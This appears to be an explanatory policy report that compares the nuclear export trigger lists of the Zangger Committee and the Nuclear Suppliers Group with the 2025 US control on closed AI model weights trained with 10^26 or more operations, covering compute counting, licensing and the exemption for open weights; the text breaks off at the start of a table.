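# Legal lines around dangerous AI: model-weight export controls, compute thresholds and the nuclear trigger lists

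## How nuclear trigger lists work, and the terms an AI list needs

Export controls are laws that require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. These laws rely on lists, which need some way to distinguish controlled items from similar ones that anyone may sell freely. Governments that export nuclear equipment have kept such lists since 1974. Diplomats call them trigger lists because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement that the recipient accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

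Since 2023 governments have looked for an equivalent line for artificial intelligence. In January 2025 the United States made the most ambitious attempt, a control on unpublished AI models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations, but it never enforced the control. Other proposals would control the chips used to train models, models that show dangerous abilities in tests, or individual models listed by name. The nuclear lists are a useful comparison because they have been in use for half a century and their faults are known.

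### A phrase the treaty left undefined

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force on 5 March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on its nuclear material. Article III.2 bars all parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state, for peaceful purposes, with either of two classes of goods unless safeguards will apply to the nuclear material involved. The first class is source material (natural or depleted uranium and thorium) and special fissionable material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium). The second is equipment and material "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material.

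A laboratory can establish that a drum holds enriched uranium much more easily than it can establish that a manufacturer made a pump, a steel tube or a block of graphite especially for nuclear use, and the treaty doesn't define that phrase. A government that read it narrowly could let its firms sell equipment without conditions, while a stricter government's firms could sell the same equipment only if the buyer accepted inspections. Both governments could claim to be keeping the treaty.

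Fifteen supplier states, some of them not yet parties to the NPT, met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to deal with this. The group took the name of its chair, Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. According to a working paper the Zangger Committee (2026) submitted to this year's NPT review conference, the members wanted to agree on what the phrase covered and on what conditions they would export such goods, "on a basis of fair commercial competition". They competed for the same contracts, so each had reason to accept conditions only if the others did too.

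The group decided that it was informal and that its decisions would not legally bind its members. It produced two memoranda, Memorandum A on nuclear material and Memorandum B on equipment and non-nuclear material, with an annex that describes each item. Each government then told the others by diplomatic note that it would apply the memoranda through its own export law, and most sent identical letters to the director general of the IAEA. The Committee now dates its consensus to 1972, but its 1990 history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export Controls* (2010), dates the memoranda to 14 August 1974. Eight governments, including the American, Soviet and British, wrote to the IAEA on 22 August 1974, according to the agency's page *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material*, and the agency circulated the list on 3 September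 as INFCIRC/209 (for "information circular").

Members call every later change to the annex a "clarification", which lets them add detail without claiming to amend the treaty. Not all members have accepted that description. In November 1977 the Committee added plants that produce heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland, the chairman's own country, objected that such plants lay outside the legal scope of Article III.2 and that listing them would quietly alter it. According to the 1990 history, the three agreed as a compromise to control the plants anyway, but under a separate commitment to a newer group of suppliers.

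### The second group and the second list

The newer group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), was formed in response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in May 1974. India had never joined the NPT, and it had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. In 1975 Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany began to meet in London, and more governments joined them between 1976 and 1978. The IAEA circulated the NSG's own history as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The London meetings could include suppliers outside the NPT, which the Zangger Committee could not easily do because its role was to interpret the treaty. In 1978 the NSG published guidelines with a trigger list, which overlaps heavily with the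 Zangger list but also covers technology, meaning the designs and know-how behind the listed equipment.

The group was inactive for thirteen years after 1978, until Iraq's clandestine weapons programme prompted it to resume work. Iraq was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards, but inspectors found the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. The NSG's history, which refers to Iraq only as "one state party", describes how it bought unlisted dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, and used them to build listed equipment.

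The NSG responded at a meeting in Warsaw in 1992 by adopting a second list, for dual-use goods that could make a major contribution to a nuclear explosive programme or to a fuel cycle outside safeguards. NSG members agreed to tell one another when they refused a sale of such goods, and not to approve a similar one without first consulting the government that had refused. They also tightened the conditions for buying anything on the trigger list. Until then, a buyer had to accept inspection of the facility that used the imported item. From 1992, a non-nuclear-weapon state had to accept safeguards on all its present and future nuclear activities, known as full-scope safeguards.

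The NSG calls its trigger list illustrative. An item is covered if it meets the test of being especially designed or prepared, and the entries are examples that help officials apply that test. This allows the list to cover items that nobody foresaw, but it leads to argument over hard cases. The dual-use list is definitive, so an item is covered only if it matches the written parameters, which the drafters keep narrow to cover goods that are both "significant" and "controllable". Exporters can therefore tell clearly whether an item is covered, but so can anyone trying to evade the controls.

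### Three entries from the current list

The Zangger Committee last amended its list in November 2025, and the full text is in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025). Memorandum B covers seven groups of items: reactors, non-nuclear materials for reactors, and plants for reprocessing spent fuel, making fuel, separating isotopes, producing heavy water, and converting uranium and plutonium. The annex gives numerical specifications for these groups.

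Nuclear-grade graphite is the simplest case. Graphite can serve as a moderator, the substance that slows neutrons in a reactor so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction, and a reactor running on natural uranium produces plutonium without any need for enrichment. Traces of boron spoil graphite for this purpose because boron absorbs neutrons. The entry therefore covers graphite with a purity better than 5 parts per million "boron equivalent" and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre, for use in a reactor, in quantities above 1 kilogram. Boron equivalent converts every impurity into the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons. The concentration of an impurity Z, in parts per million, is multiplied by

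(σ_Z × A_B) / (σ_B × A_Z)

where σ is an element's tendency to capture slow neutrons (its cross-section) and A its atomic mass. For cadmium, with a cross-section of about 2,520 barns against 767 for boron and an atomic mass of 112.4 against 10.8, the factor comes to roughly 0.32. One part per million of cadmium thus uses up about 0.3 of the 5 parts allowed. Any competent laboratory can do the assay and will get the same answer.

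Heavy water is also a moderator. It contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, in place of ordinary hydrogen. The list covers deuterium, heavy water and other deuterium compounds in which the ratio of deuterium to hydrogen atoms exceeds 1 to 5,000, slightly above the ratio in natural water, about 1 to 6,400. A sale is controlled when the material is for a reactor and one country receives more than 200 kilograms of deuterium atoms in a calendar year. Deuterium makes up about a fifth of heavy water's mass, so the limit is roughly one tonne of heavy water. The November 2025 amendment added a note clarifying that sales for other purposes are not controlled.

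The entries for centrifuge parts show how a list can describe a machine by the physical stress it must withstand. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in a thin-walled cylinder, so that the heavier isotope drifts outwards. According to the IAEA text, the cylinder wall moves at around 300 metres per second or more. The text lists rotor tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres and a diameter between 75 and 650 millimetres, if they are made of maraging steel (a very strong nickel steel) with a tensile strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals, aluminium alloy with a tensile strength of at least 0.46 gigapascals, or high-strength fibre such as carbon fibre.

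Those strengths follow from the physics. The stress in a thin spinning ring equals its density times the square of its rim speed, so the ring bursts at a speed of √(strength ÷ density). The limit is about 490 metres per second for maraging steel, with a density of about 8,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and about 405 for the aluminium alloy, with a density of about 2,800. Ordinary structural steel, with a strength near 0.4 gigapascals, would burst at about 225 metres per second, which is too slow to enrich uranium. The figures in the entry therefore separate tubes that could enrich uranium from tubes that could not. The control has no minimum quantity, so it applies even to a single rotor tube.

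The stationary parts of a centrifuge are harder to identify as enrichment equipment. According to the annex, many of them are easy to make from common materials. The annex suggests that officials consider the quantity ordered, because an enrichment plant needs thousands of each part. An order for five thousand motor stators therefore needs an explanation, even though an order for ten may not.

The IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) contains the list as it stood 35 years earlier, and comparing the two versions gives an idea of what has changed.

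| Item | 1990 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-grade graphite | Better than 5 ppm boron equivalent, above 1.50 g/cm³; more than 30 tonnes per recipient in 12 months | Same purity and density; for reactor use; more than 1 kg |
| Deuterium and heavy water | Ratio above 1:5,000; for reactor use; more than 200 kg of deuterium per recipient in 12 months | Same ratio, use and quantity, counted by calendar year |
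| Zirconium tubes for reactors | More than 500 kg in 12 months | Fuel cladding: more than 10 kg |
| Primary coolant pumps | Pumps for liquid metal only | Pumps and circulators for any primary coolant |
| Complete reactors | All except those designed to make no more than 100 g of plutonium a year | All fission reactors; fusion reactors excluded |

The technical properties that define graphite and heavy water on the list have not changed, because they depend on how neutrons behave. The quantity limit for heavy water is also unchanged, but the limits for zirconium tubes and graphite have fallen sharply, by a factor of 30,000 for graphite. To offset the lower limit, the graphite entry now includes a condition about use. In 1990 an exporter could tell whether graphite was covered by weighing it and testing its purity, but now the exporter's government must also determine whether the buyer intends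 to use it in a reactor.

### What the exporter must do

Suppose a firm receives an order from abroad for 20 tonnes of graphite that meets the purity and density figures. Before shipping, it must get a licence from its national authority, since neither the Zangger Committee nor the NSG issues licences or votes on them. Britain's authority, the Export Control Joint Unit, assesses such applications together with a non-proliferation unit in the energy department, according to its guidance *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Energy handles nuclear technology and assistance, and the Department of Commerce handles dual-use goods, according to the commission's brochure *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

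The authority asks what the graphite is for. If it is for electrodes in a steelworks, the trigger list does not apply, though other controls may. If it is for a reactor, the authority asks who will receive it. The conditions in the Zangger memoranda apply to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, because those inside it have already accepted safeguards. The exporting government must tell such a recipient, as a condition of supply, that nuclear material produced or used in the facility may not go into weapons or other nuclear explosives. Before it authorises the export, it must satisfy itself that an agreement with the IAEA will place that material under safeguards. It must also obtain an assurance that the recipient will not pass the item on to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards too.

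The NSG sets stricter conditions and applies them to every non-nuclear-weapon state. Its guidelines, in the version circulated in the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), require formal assurances between governments that the item will not be used for nuclear explosives, a full-scope safeguards agreement in force, physical protection against theft, and the same assurances from anyone to whom the recipient later transfers the item. The July 2023 edition, the group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023), keeps the safeguards conditions. Even when a buyer meets every condition, the supplier should refuse unless it is satisfied that the sale would not contribute to proliferation. The group added this clause, its "Non-Proliferation Principle", in 1994 for states whose treaty membership might not guarantee their conduct.

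The guidelines set stricter conditions for plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. The recipient must be an NPT party in full compliance with the treaty and must have no unresolved serious breach of its safeguards agreement. Suppliers should seek a binding promise that an enrichment plant will never enrich beyond 20%. If the plant uses established enrichment technology, they should supply it in a form that the buyer can operate but not copy, and withhold the design and manufacturing knowledge. The conditions thus become stricter from graphite to enrichment plants, up to outright refusal.

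### Five tests for a workable list

Five features of the nuclear lists help explain why competing exporters have followed them for so long. The features have always occurred together, so nobody can show that any single one is necessary, but each can still serve as a test for a proposed AI list.

The items on nuclear trigger lists are physical and measurable. An official can weigh or assay graphite, or measure a rotor tube with callipers, and an official in another country will get the same numbers. Governments using the same list can therefore reach the same verdict without having to trust one another's judgement, and a firm can find out in advance whether it needs a licence.

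The listed items are also closely tied to the danger. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium (or, more rarely, uranium-233), and nearly everything on the trigger list either is such material or helps to make it. When the NSG considers a new entry, it asks whether the item is especially designed or prepared for processing, using or producing special fissionable material. Members also use this test to remove entries. In November 2025 the Zangger Committee deleted its entry for infrared absorption analysers, which heavy-water plants use, on the ground that nobody designs these instruments specially for such plants. It would be hard to justify including items on a list with a looser link to the danger, and even harder to justify removing them.

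Nuclear technology has changed slowly enough for a committee that works by consensus to keep up. The Zangger Committee (2015) counted ten clarification exercises in four decades, and further revisions followed in 2017, 2020 and 2025. The 1984 revision caught up with ten years of progress in centrifuges. The April 1994 revision, the largest expansion of the enrichment section up to that time, added detailed equipment for laser, chemical and other methods of enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) posts agreed changes after each annual meeting and sends them to the IAEA for official publication every three years, and each government chooses which of the two dates to act on. National law can lag further. *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes a US rule that carried out changes the NSG had agreed in June 2019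 and June 2022, so the older changes waited more than three years, a delay that matters little for graphite.

When the lists began, few countries could supply the goods. Fifteen states wrote the first list, and seven started the London talks. The Zangger Committee now has 39 members and the NSG has 48, and all five nuclear-weapon states, including China and Russia, belong to both. The small number of founding members mattered because decisions required consensus, which gave each member a veto, and because a single large supplier outside the group could have made the sales that members refused.

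Sales of listed items can still go ahead, subject to inspection and a set of promises. The NSG says its members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. Outsiders cannot check this because the notices of refusal are confidential, but it fits the incentives. An exporter loses little by complying when most sales go through, and a buyer with peaceful aims has little reason to look for another seller. The arrangement relies on an international inspectorate, separate from the lists, that has the right to enter the buyer's facilities and the means to measure what is there.

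### Where the lists leak

Iraq exposed a gap in controls that cover only items designed especially for nuclear use. A machine tool that shapes centrifuge rotors may also shape aircraft parts, and it wasn't designed especially for uranium. Dual-use goods like this therefore fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. The NSG's dual-use list covers some of them, and in 2004 the group added a "catch-all", under which a government can control an unlisted item if it is or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. By adding it, the group in effect admitted that no list of items is complete. The catch-all also requires licensing offices to judge a buyer's intentions rather than measure an item, and many lack the intelligence information to do that.

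The conditions about reactor use have the same weakness on a smaller scale. They spare makers of ordinary graphite and industrial users of deuterium a pointless control, but they also let a buyer avoid the list by lying about the intended use, which a graphite purity assay cannot detect. The problem also affects the isotope-separation section of the list because, according to the annex, plants that separate stable isotopes for medicine and research use much the same equipment as those that enrich uranium. The uranium controls apply to both kinds of plant for some methods, including centrifuges, while governments are to judge other methods case by case.

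Neither arrangement has legal force of its own. The Zangger Committee's 1990 history states that its understandings "have no status in international law", and each government keeps discretion over how it interprets and applies them. The NSG's guidelines are binding only through national legislation. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget; Japan handles the paperwork through its mission in Vienna, and Germany hosts the website. The group can relax its rules without amending a treaty when its larger members want it to. It was founded because of a nuclear test by India, yet in September 2008 it adopted a policy that allows trigger-list exports to India's safeguarded civilian facilities. India has nuclear weapons and has never accepted full-scope safeguards, but in return for the exception it undertook, among other things, to continue its moratorium on tests and to separate its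 civilian plants from its military ones.

Some nuclear suppliers are outside the NSG. India and Pakistan have applied to join, and its members have turned them down each time because neither belongs to the NPT, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research and advocacy organisation in Washington. A state may declare that it follows the guidelines without joining, but the NSG does not verify such declarations. When a buyer can get a controlled item from a seller the controls don't cover, export-control lawyers call this foreign availability. Greater foreign availability makes a list more costly for the exporters who follow it and less of an obstacle to the buyers it was meant for. Foreign availability is also a question for AI, where the suppliers include Chinese as well as American companies.

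Recipient states object that they took no part in writing the guidelines, and some have suspected the NSG of using non-proliferation to keep nuclear technology to itself. The group rejects the charge and points to its publications, seminars and open invitation to new suppliers. However, it keeps its deliberations confidential, which it says makes frank discussion and consensus possible.

### The terms an AI list needs

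The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions that take in text, images or other data and produce a response. A model's abilities depend on its parameters, which are numbers that start out random. During training, the developer's software repeatedly adjusts these numbers as the model works through an enormous body of data. The resulting numbers are the model weights, and without them the model produces nothing useful. They are stored as an ordinary computer file. Llama 3.1 405B, which the US company Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model and make further copies at almost no cost.

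The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights file private and usually lets customers send requests to a copy on its servers. An open-weight model's file is published for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama. Once the file is public, export licensing can no longer control who gets it, and US export law has long excluded most published technology and software.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a stated item to a stated recipient, often on conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export licensing for most commercial goods and technology and runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations include a control list, and each entry on it has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, BIS created entry 4E091 in January 2025 for the weights of certain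 advanced closed-weight models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry describes the item and gives the reasons for controlling it, which exporters can use to work out which destinations require a licence.

A drafter needs a numerical property to decide which models an entry covers. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty or restriction applies. The main alternative is a capability threshold, which applies once a model reaches a certain level in tests of what it can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack.

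Training compute can be estimated without access to the developer's machines. For the standard design of language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. The 6 has a simple origin. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this takes about twice as many, or 4. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is

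6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Meta's technical report gives the same figure, just under 40% of 10^26 operations. An outsider who knows the hardware can check it by multiplying the number of chips by the operations each one sustains per second and by the length of the run in seconds. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible sustained rate for chips of that generation, 16,000 chips would take about 69 days to reach that total.

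The rule leaves out some of the computation needed to process very long texts. Many models use a design called mixture of experts, which activates only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the parameter count in the rule should include only the active ones. The rule also covers only a single training run, so a regulation has to specify whether abandoned runs, later rounds of training and the computing used to generate artificial training data count towards total compute.

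## A line at 10^26 operations: the 2025 US control on closed model weights

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered most of these counting questions in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply. Most of it deals with chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list, covering the weights of closed-weight models trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS abandoned the rule before the compliance date, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, marks it as defunct in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). No company ever had to apply for a licence under 4E091, so the rule's text is the only evidence of how the control would have worked.

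### The case for counting operations

To identify the harms it wanted to prevent, BIS relied on a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which warned that AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks, serve foreign militaries and intelligence services, and assist mass surveillance. An adversary who wants to run a model without its developer's cooperation needs the model's architecture, supporting code and weights. BIS thought the architecture and code were hard to protect, because developers often publish them and competitors can reverse-engineer much of the rest. Weights are much harder to reproduce, because making them requires vast quantities of data and thousands of advanced chips running for several months or more. BIS concluded that controlling both the chips and the finished weights would make it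 hard for countries of concern to train or acquire an advanced model.

A single leak of weights could do lasting damage. Developers of closed models usually add safeguards that make a model refuse requests for help with, say, a chemical weapon. Anyone who holds the weights can remove those safeguards more easily than a customer who only sends requests. Thieves can also copy the file and send it anywhere in the world at once, BIS wrote, and a terrorist group that obtained it could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Nuclear goods carry less of this risk, because a buyer who diverts a shipment of centrifuge rotors gets only those rotors and must still build and run a plant.

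BIS chose training compute to identify the dangerous weights, calling it "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model". It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset and the amount of compute. Researchers disagreed about whether extra compute was better spent on more parameters or more data, but BIS wrote that they broadly agreed that more compute goes with better performance "given a fixed model architecture". Developers also set a compute budget before training begins, so a company could know in advance whether its next model would fall under the entry, which it could not know if the entry relied on a test of dangerous abilities.

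The agency wrote that "better measures of model capabilities may become available over time" and promised to consider them. The condition that the architecture stay fixed is also a major limitation of the proxy, because developers constantly change their architectures and training methods. How well the proxy works under those changes is a separate question.

BIS argued that controlling models below 10^26 operations would be useless because they were already stored in data centres around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones. Nuclear suppliers face the same problem of foreign availability, and BIS tried to avoid it by setting the line above every model already in circulation. For models above the line, BIS relied on technical experts across the US government, who agreed that such models would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.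 Unlike the availability of weaker models, which could be observed in January 2025, this was a forecast about models that mostly did not exist yet. BIS published no test results to support it and no calculation that favours 10^26 over, for example, 5 × 10^25.

The agency also did not expect to keep any particular model out of foreign hands forever. It described a "staged" diffusion that would give the government and developers time to study each new generation of models and work out safety measures before the weights spread.

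### What counts as an operation

The entry is one line long: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Its technical notes define parameters as any values that a model learns during training, so the term means weights. Operations are the mathematical operations used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset, and in later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, but not those used to collect and clean the data.

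The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the previous section's rule of thumb, 6 operations per weight per data point, into the regulation. The notes require a developer to count every step of training this way, whatever the hardware. Idle chip time doesn't count. The notes also don't adjust for the length of the numbers involved, as the US measure of chip performance does, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 16-bit one.

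A developer could try to stay below a compute line by training a large model, using it to write training material, and then training a smaller model on that material. The smaller model would have some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the recorded compute. Under Technical Note 3, if more than ten percent of the smaller model's training operations use unpublished data that a single other model generated, the developer must add the operations spent on generating that data to the smaller model's total. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations spent on training that model too.

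Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on text written by an unpublished in-house model. The in-house model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train, and writing the text took another 3 × 10^24. The total is

4 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^25 + 0.3 × 10^25 = 1.23 × 10^26 operations,

so the new model falls under the entry although neither model reached 10^26 on its own. If the company had used a published model of the same size to write the text, the total would be only 4.3 × 10^25. With generated text in a twentieth of the training instead of a fifth, nothing would be added at all.

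To prevent inflated totals, the note has the developer add the training operations of only the largest model when several unpublished models supplied the data, and never count the same training operation twice. The note also treats different versions of one model as a single data-generating model. Read literally, this would cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and learns from the attempts that succeed, because an earlier version of the model generates the training data. The developer would have to count the computing spent on those attempts if they were used in more than a tenth of the training.

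The notes do not mention abandoned runs. Under them, the total consists of the operations used to train the model, so a failed run that contributed nothing to the final weights seems not to count.

### Who needed a licence and who could expect one

The licence requirement covered every country, including close allies. It applied to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Without an exemption, an American AI company would have needed licences for many of its own engineers. The rule exempted permanent regular employees of any nationality at companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 other places.

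Twelve of the 18 are in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose them because their governments had taken steps to stop advanced technology from being diverted, and because firms there were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Poland, Portugal and Greece are in NATO but were not on the list.

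For everyone else, BIS would presume denial, meaning it would refuse an application unless the applicant gave it a good reason not to. The presumption depended on where the company receiving the weights, or its ultimate parent, was headquartered. It would have applied to a Singaporean bank's branch in Paris but not to a French bank's branch in Singapore.

The document is less clear about applications involving companies from the listed countries. One passage of the preamble says BIS will presume denial for "every license application", and Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) summarised the policy that way. Another passage says BIS will presume approval for the listed destinations, as does *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The regulation at the end of the document,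 which is the part with legal force, contains a presumption of denial only for companies headquartered outside the list, and no presumption of approval for model weights. On that reading, BIS would have decided applications from companies headquartered in the listed countries without a presumption either way.

BIS's presumption of denial differs sharply from nuclear practice, where suppliers can approve most sales because inspectors check the buyer's plant afterwards. No inspectorate exists for model weights, and an inspector who found a file in the right place could not tell whether someone had also copied it elsewhere. BIS gave a similar reason for its policy: one diversion could be extremely harmful, and further copies would be difficult to stop.

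### The exception for allied companies

Most allied companies would not have needed to apply for a licence, because the rule created License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). A licence exception lets an exporter export without one if the transaction meets stated conditions. For model weights, the recipient or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in one of the listed countries. The recipient could not be located in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. It also had to store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements.

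The United States is on the list, so the exception also covered American companies that keep copies of their own models abroad. They were probably its most likely users. BIS noted that US developers may need to store models at foreign facilities to serve customers there well, and that developers of the most advanced closed models otherwise kept tight control of the weights.

The requirements, which were to apply from 15 January 2026, are unusually concrete:

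- The data centre had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, with an accredited outside assessor certifying this every year. There could be no windows around the servers. The site needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- The weights had to sit on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. The operator had to log usage, and to monitor and limit the rate at which information could leave through every interface connected to the weights.
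- The operator had to vet staff before giving them unescorted access, exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and run a programme to detect insider threats.

The limit on outgoing information relied on large weights files taking a long time to steal. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less at its permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined programming interface that it had secured against such theft. Extracting a closed model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights file is about 810 gigabytes, would take six months at roughly 51 kilobytes a second. A chatbot that writes 50 tokens a second sends each user about 200 bytes a second, so a few hundred simultaneous conversations would exceed that rate. In practice, the requirement for a secured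 interface would have applied to almost any commercial service.

These safeguards were conditions for sending weights abroad. A developer that kept its weights on servers in the United States exported nothing, so BIS could not use the entry to require the same safeguards there. BIS cited the risk of theft as a reason for the control, but the control could reduce that risk only for copies held overseas.

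### Models trained abroad, rented computers and paying customers

American export law normally applies to American goods. A foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with controlled US technology. Earlier rules of this kind were designed for factories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote one for model weights that treated a data centre as the factory, its advanced chips as a "major component" of the plant, and the weights as the product. If the chips fell under US export law, so did the weights of any model trained on them with 10^26 or more operations. Most advanced chips fall under it wherever they are made, because their makers rely on American designs, software or tools.

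If a French developer trained such a model in France on chips covered by the rule, the weights would be subject to American law as soon as they existed. The developer could copy them to its own data centre in Brazil under License Exception AIA if the data centre met the security conditions. It would need a licence to sell a copy to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would refuse one by default. Even selling a copy to another French company would count as a transfer within a foreign country, so it would need either a licence or the exception.

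Under a note to the rule, the control still applied after fine-tuning or quantization (storing the weights as shorter numbers to save space), even if the developer used uncontrolled chips for that work. The rule would not have covered a developer that did all its training on chips outside US jurisdiction. BIS considered this gap small because it believed that nobody could complete a run of 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology.

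A foreign company's American subsidiary could rent chips from a cloud provider in the United States and train a model there. No export would take place until the subsidiary sent the weights to its parent. BIS therefore added a 28th item to its "red flags", a published list of warning signs that should prompt exporters to ask questions before going ahead. The new red flag applied when a cloud provider helped to train a model covered by 4E091 for a company that was headquartered, or whose parent was headquartered, outside the listed countries. The provider was to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to obtain one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be guilty of aiding a violation.

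The rule placed no new restrictions on customers who use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Businesses in Brazil or Poland could keep using the most advanced American models this way, even though they could expect to be refused a copy of the weights. BIS saw API access as the way to spread the economic benefits of AI without spreading the weights, and the developer's safeguards would stay in place. Nuclear suppliers follow similar logic when they provide enrichment technology that the buyer can operate but not copy. However, a customer who gets around a model's safeguards can misuse it without possessing the weights, and an export control on the weights does not prevent that.

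### Why published weights stayed free

The entry did not cover published weights. One reason is that the EAR have long excluded most published technology, but BIS also argued for the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because they had used less compute and partly because closed developers had private techniques that got more ability out of the same compute.

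BIS also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups use open weights to study model safety and build defences against cyberattacks. Small companies use them for products that the large developers lack the expertise to make, and BIS gave the example of translation software. Governments and outside researchers can examine an open model for dangers, whereas the weights of a closed model are available only to its developer, those who negotiate with the developer, and anyone who steals them.

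Under the exemption, a developer with a model far above 10^26 operations could have posted the weights online for everyone, including the military of an embargoed country, without a licence. But the same developer would have needed a licence to give a single copy to a bank in Warsaw, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. The security guidelines end with a clause stating that nothing in them prevents the "intentional publication" of weights.

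The exemption for open weights is easier to defend as a judgement about January 2025 than as a general principle. Commercial developers had a strong reason not to give away their most expensive models, and the models that others had published were weaker. BIS qualified its reasons with phrases such as "for now" and "currently", and it cited a commitment by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, another Commerce Department agency, to keep monitoring open models for new risks. If an open model ever matched the closed models that BIS considered dangerous, BIS would lose one of its main reasons for the exemption.

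### A line that moved with the best open model

The exemption for open weights raised two problems for the drafters. First, users of open models often train them further, and the resulting weights may be private. Second, once a powerful open model is available to everyone, there is little point in restricting closed models that are no better. Two notes at the end of the entry dealt with these problems, and together they allowed the threshold to move from 10^26 operations.

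Note 2 exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model using the most efficient published methods. A combination of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities) determines which published model is the most advanced. The threshold is an estimate and can differ from the compute that model's developer actually used. The developer might have used twice as many operations as necessary, or far fewer than the estimate if it had an unpublished shortcut.

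Note 1 exempts published weights from the control. It also exempts private models derived from them, unless the additional training exceeds both 2.5 × 10^25 operations and 25 percent of the Note 2 figure. The preamble gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the regulation has 2.5 × 10^25, which is a quarter of 10^26 and so matches the 25 percent limit. The ten percent figure elsewhere in the entry applies only to the rule on generated training data.

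If M stands for the Note 2 figure, the notes come to two formulas. A closed model needs a licence if its training took at least

max(10^26, M) operations,

and the further training allowed on an open model is

max(2.5 × 10^25, M ÷ 4) operations.

Suppose that matching the best open model would take 2 × 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations can then be exported without a licence, although it exceeds the 10^26 figure in the entry's heading. A company may also train an open model for up to 5 × 10^25 further operations, keep the result private, and export it without a licence. The table shows how both limits change with M.

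| Operations needed to match the best open model (M) | Closed models need a licence from | Further training allowed on an open model |
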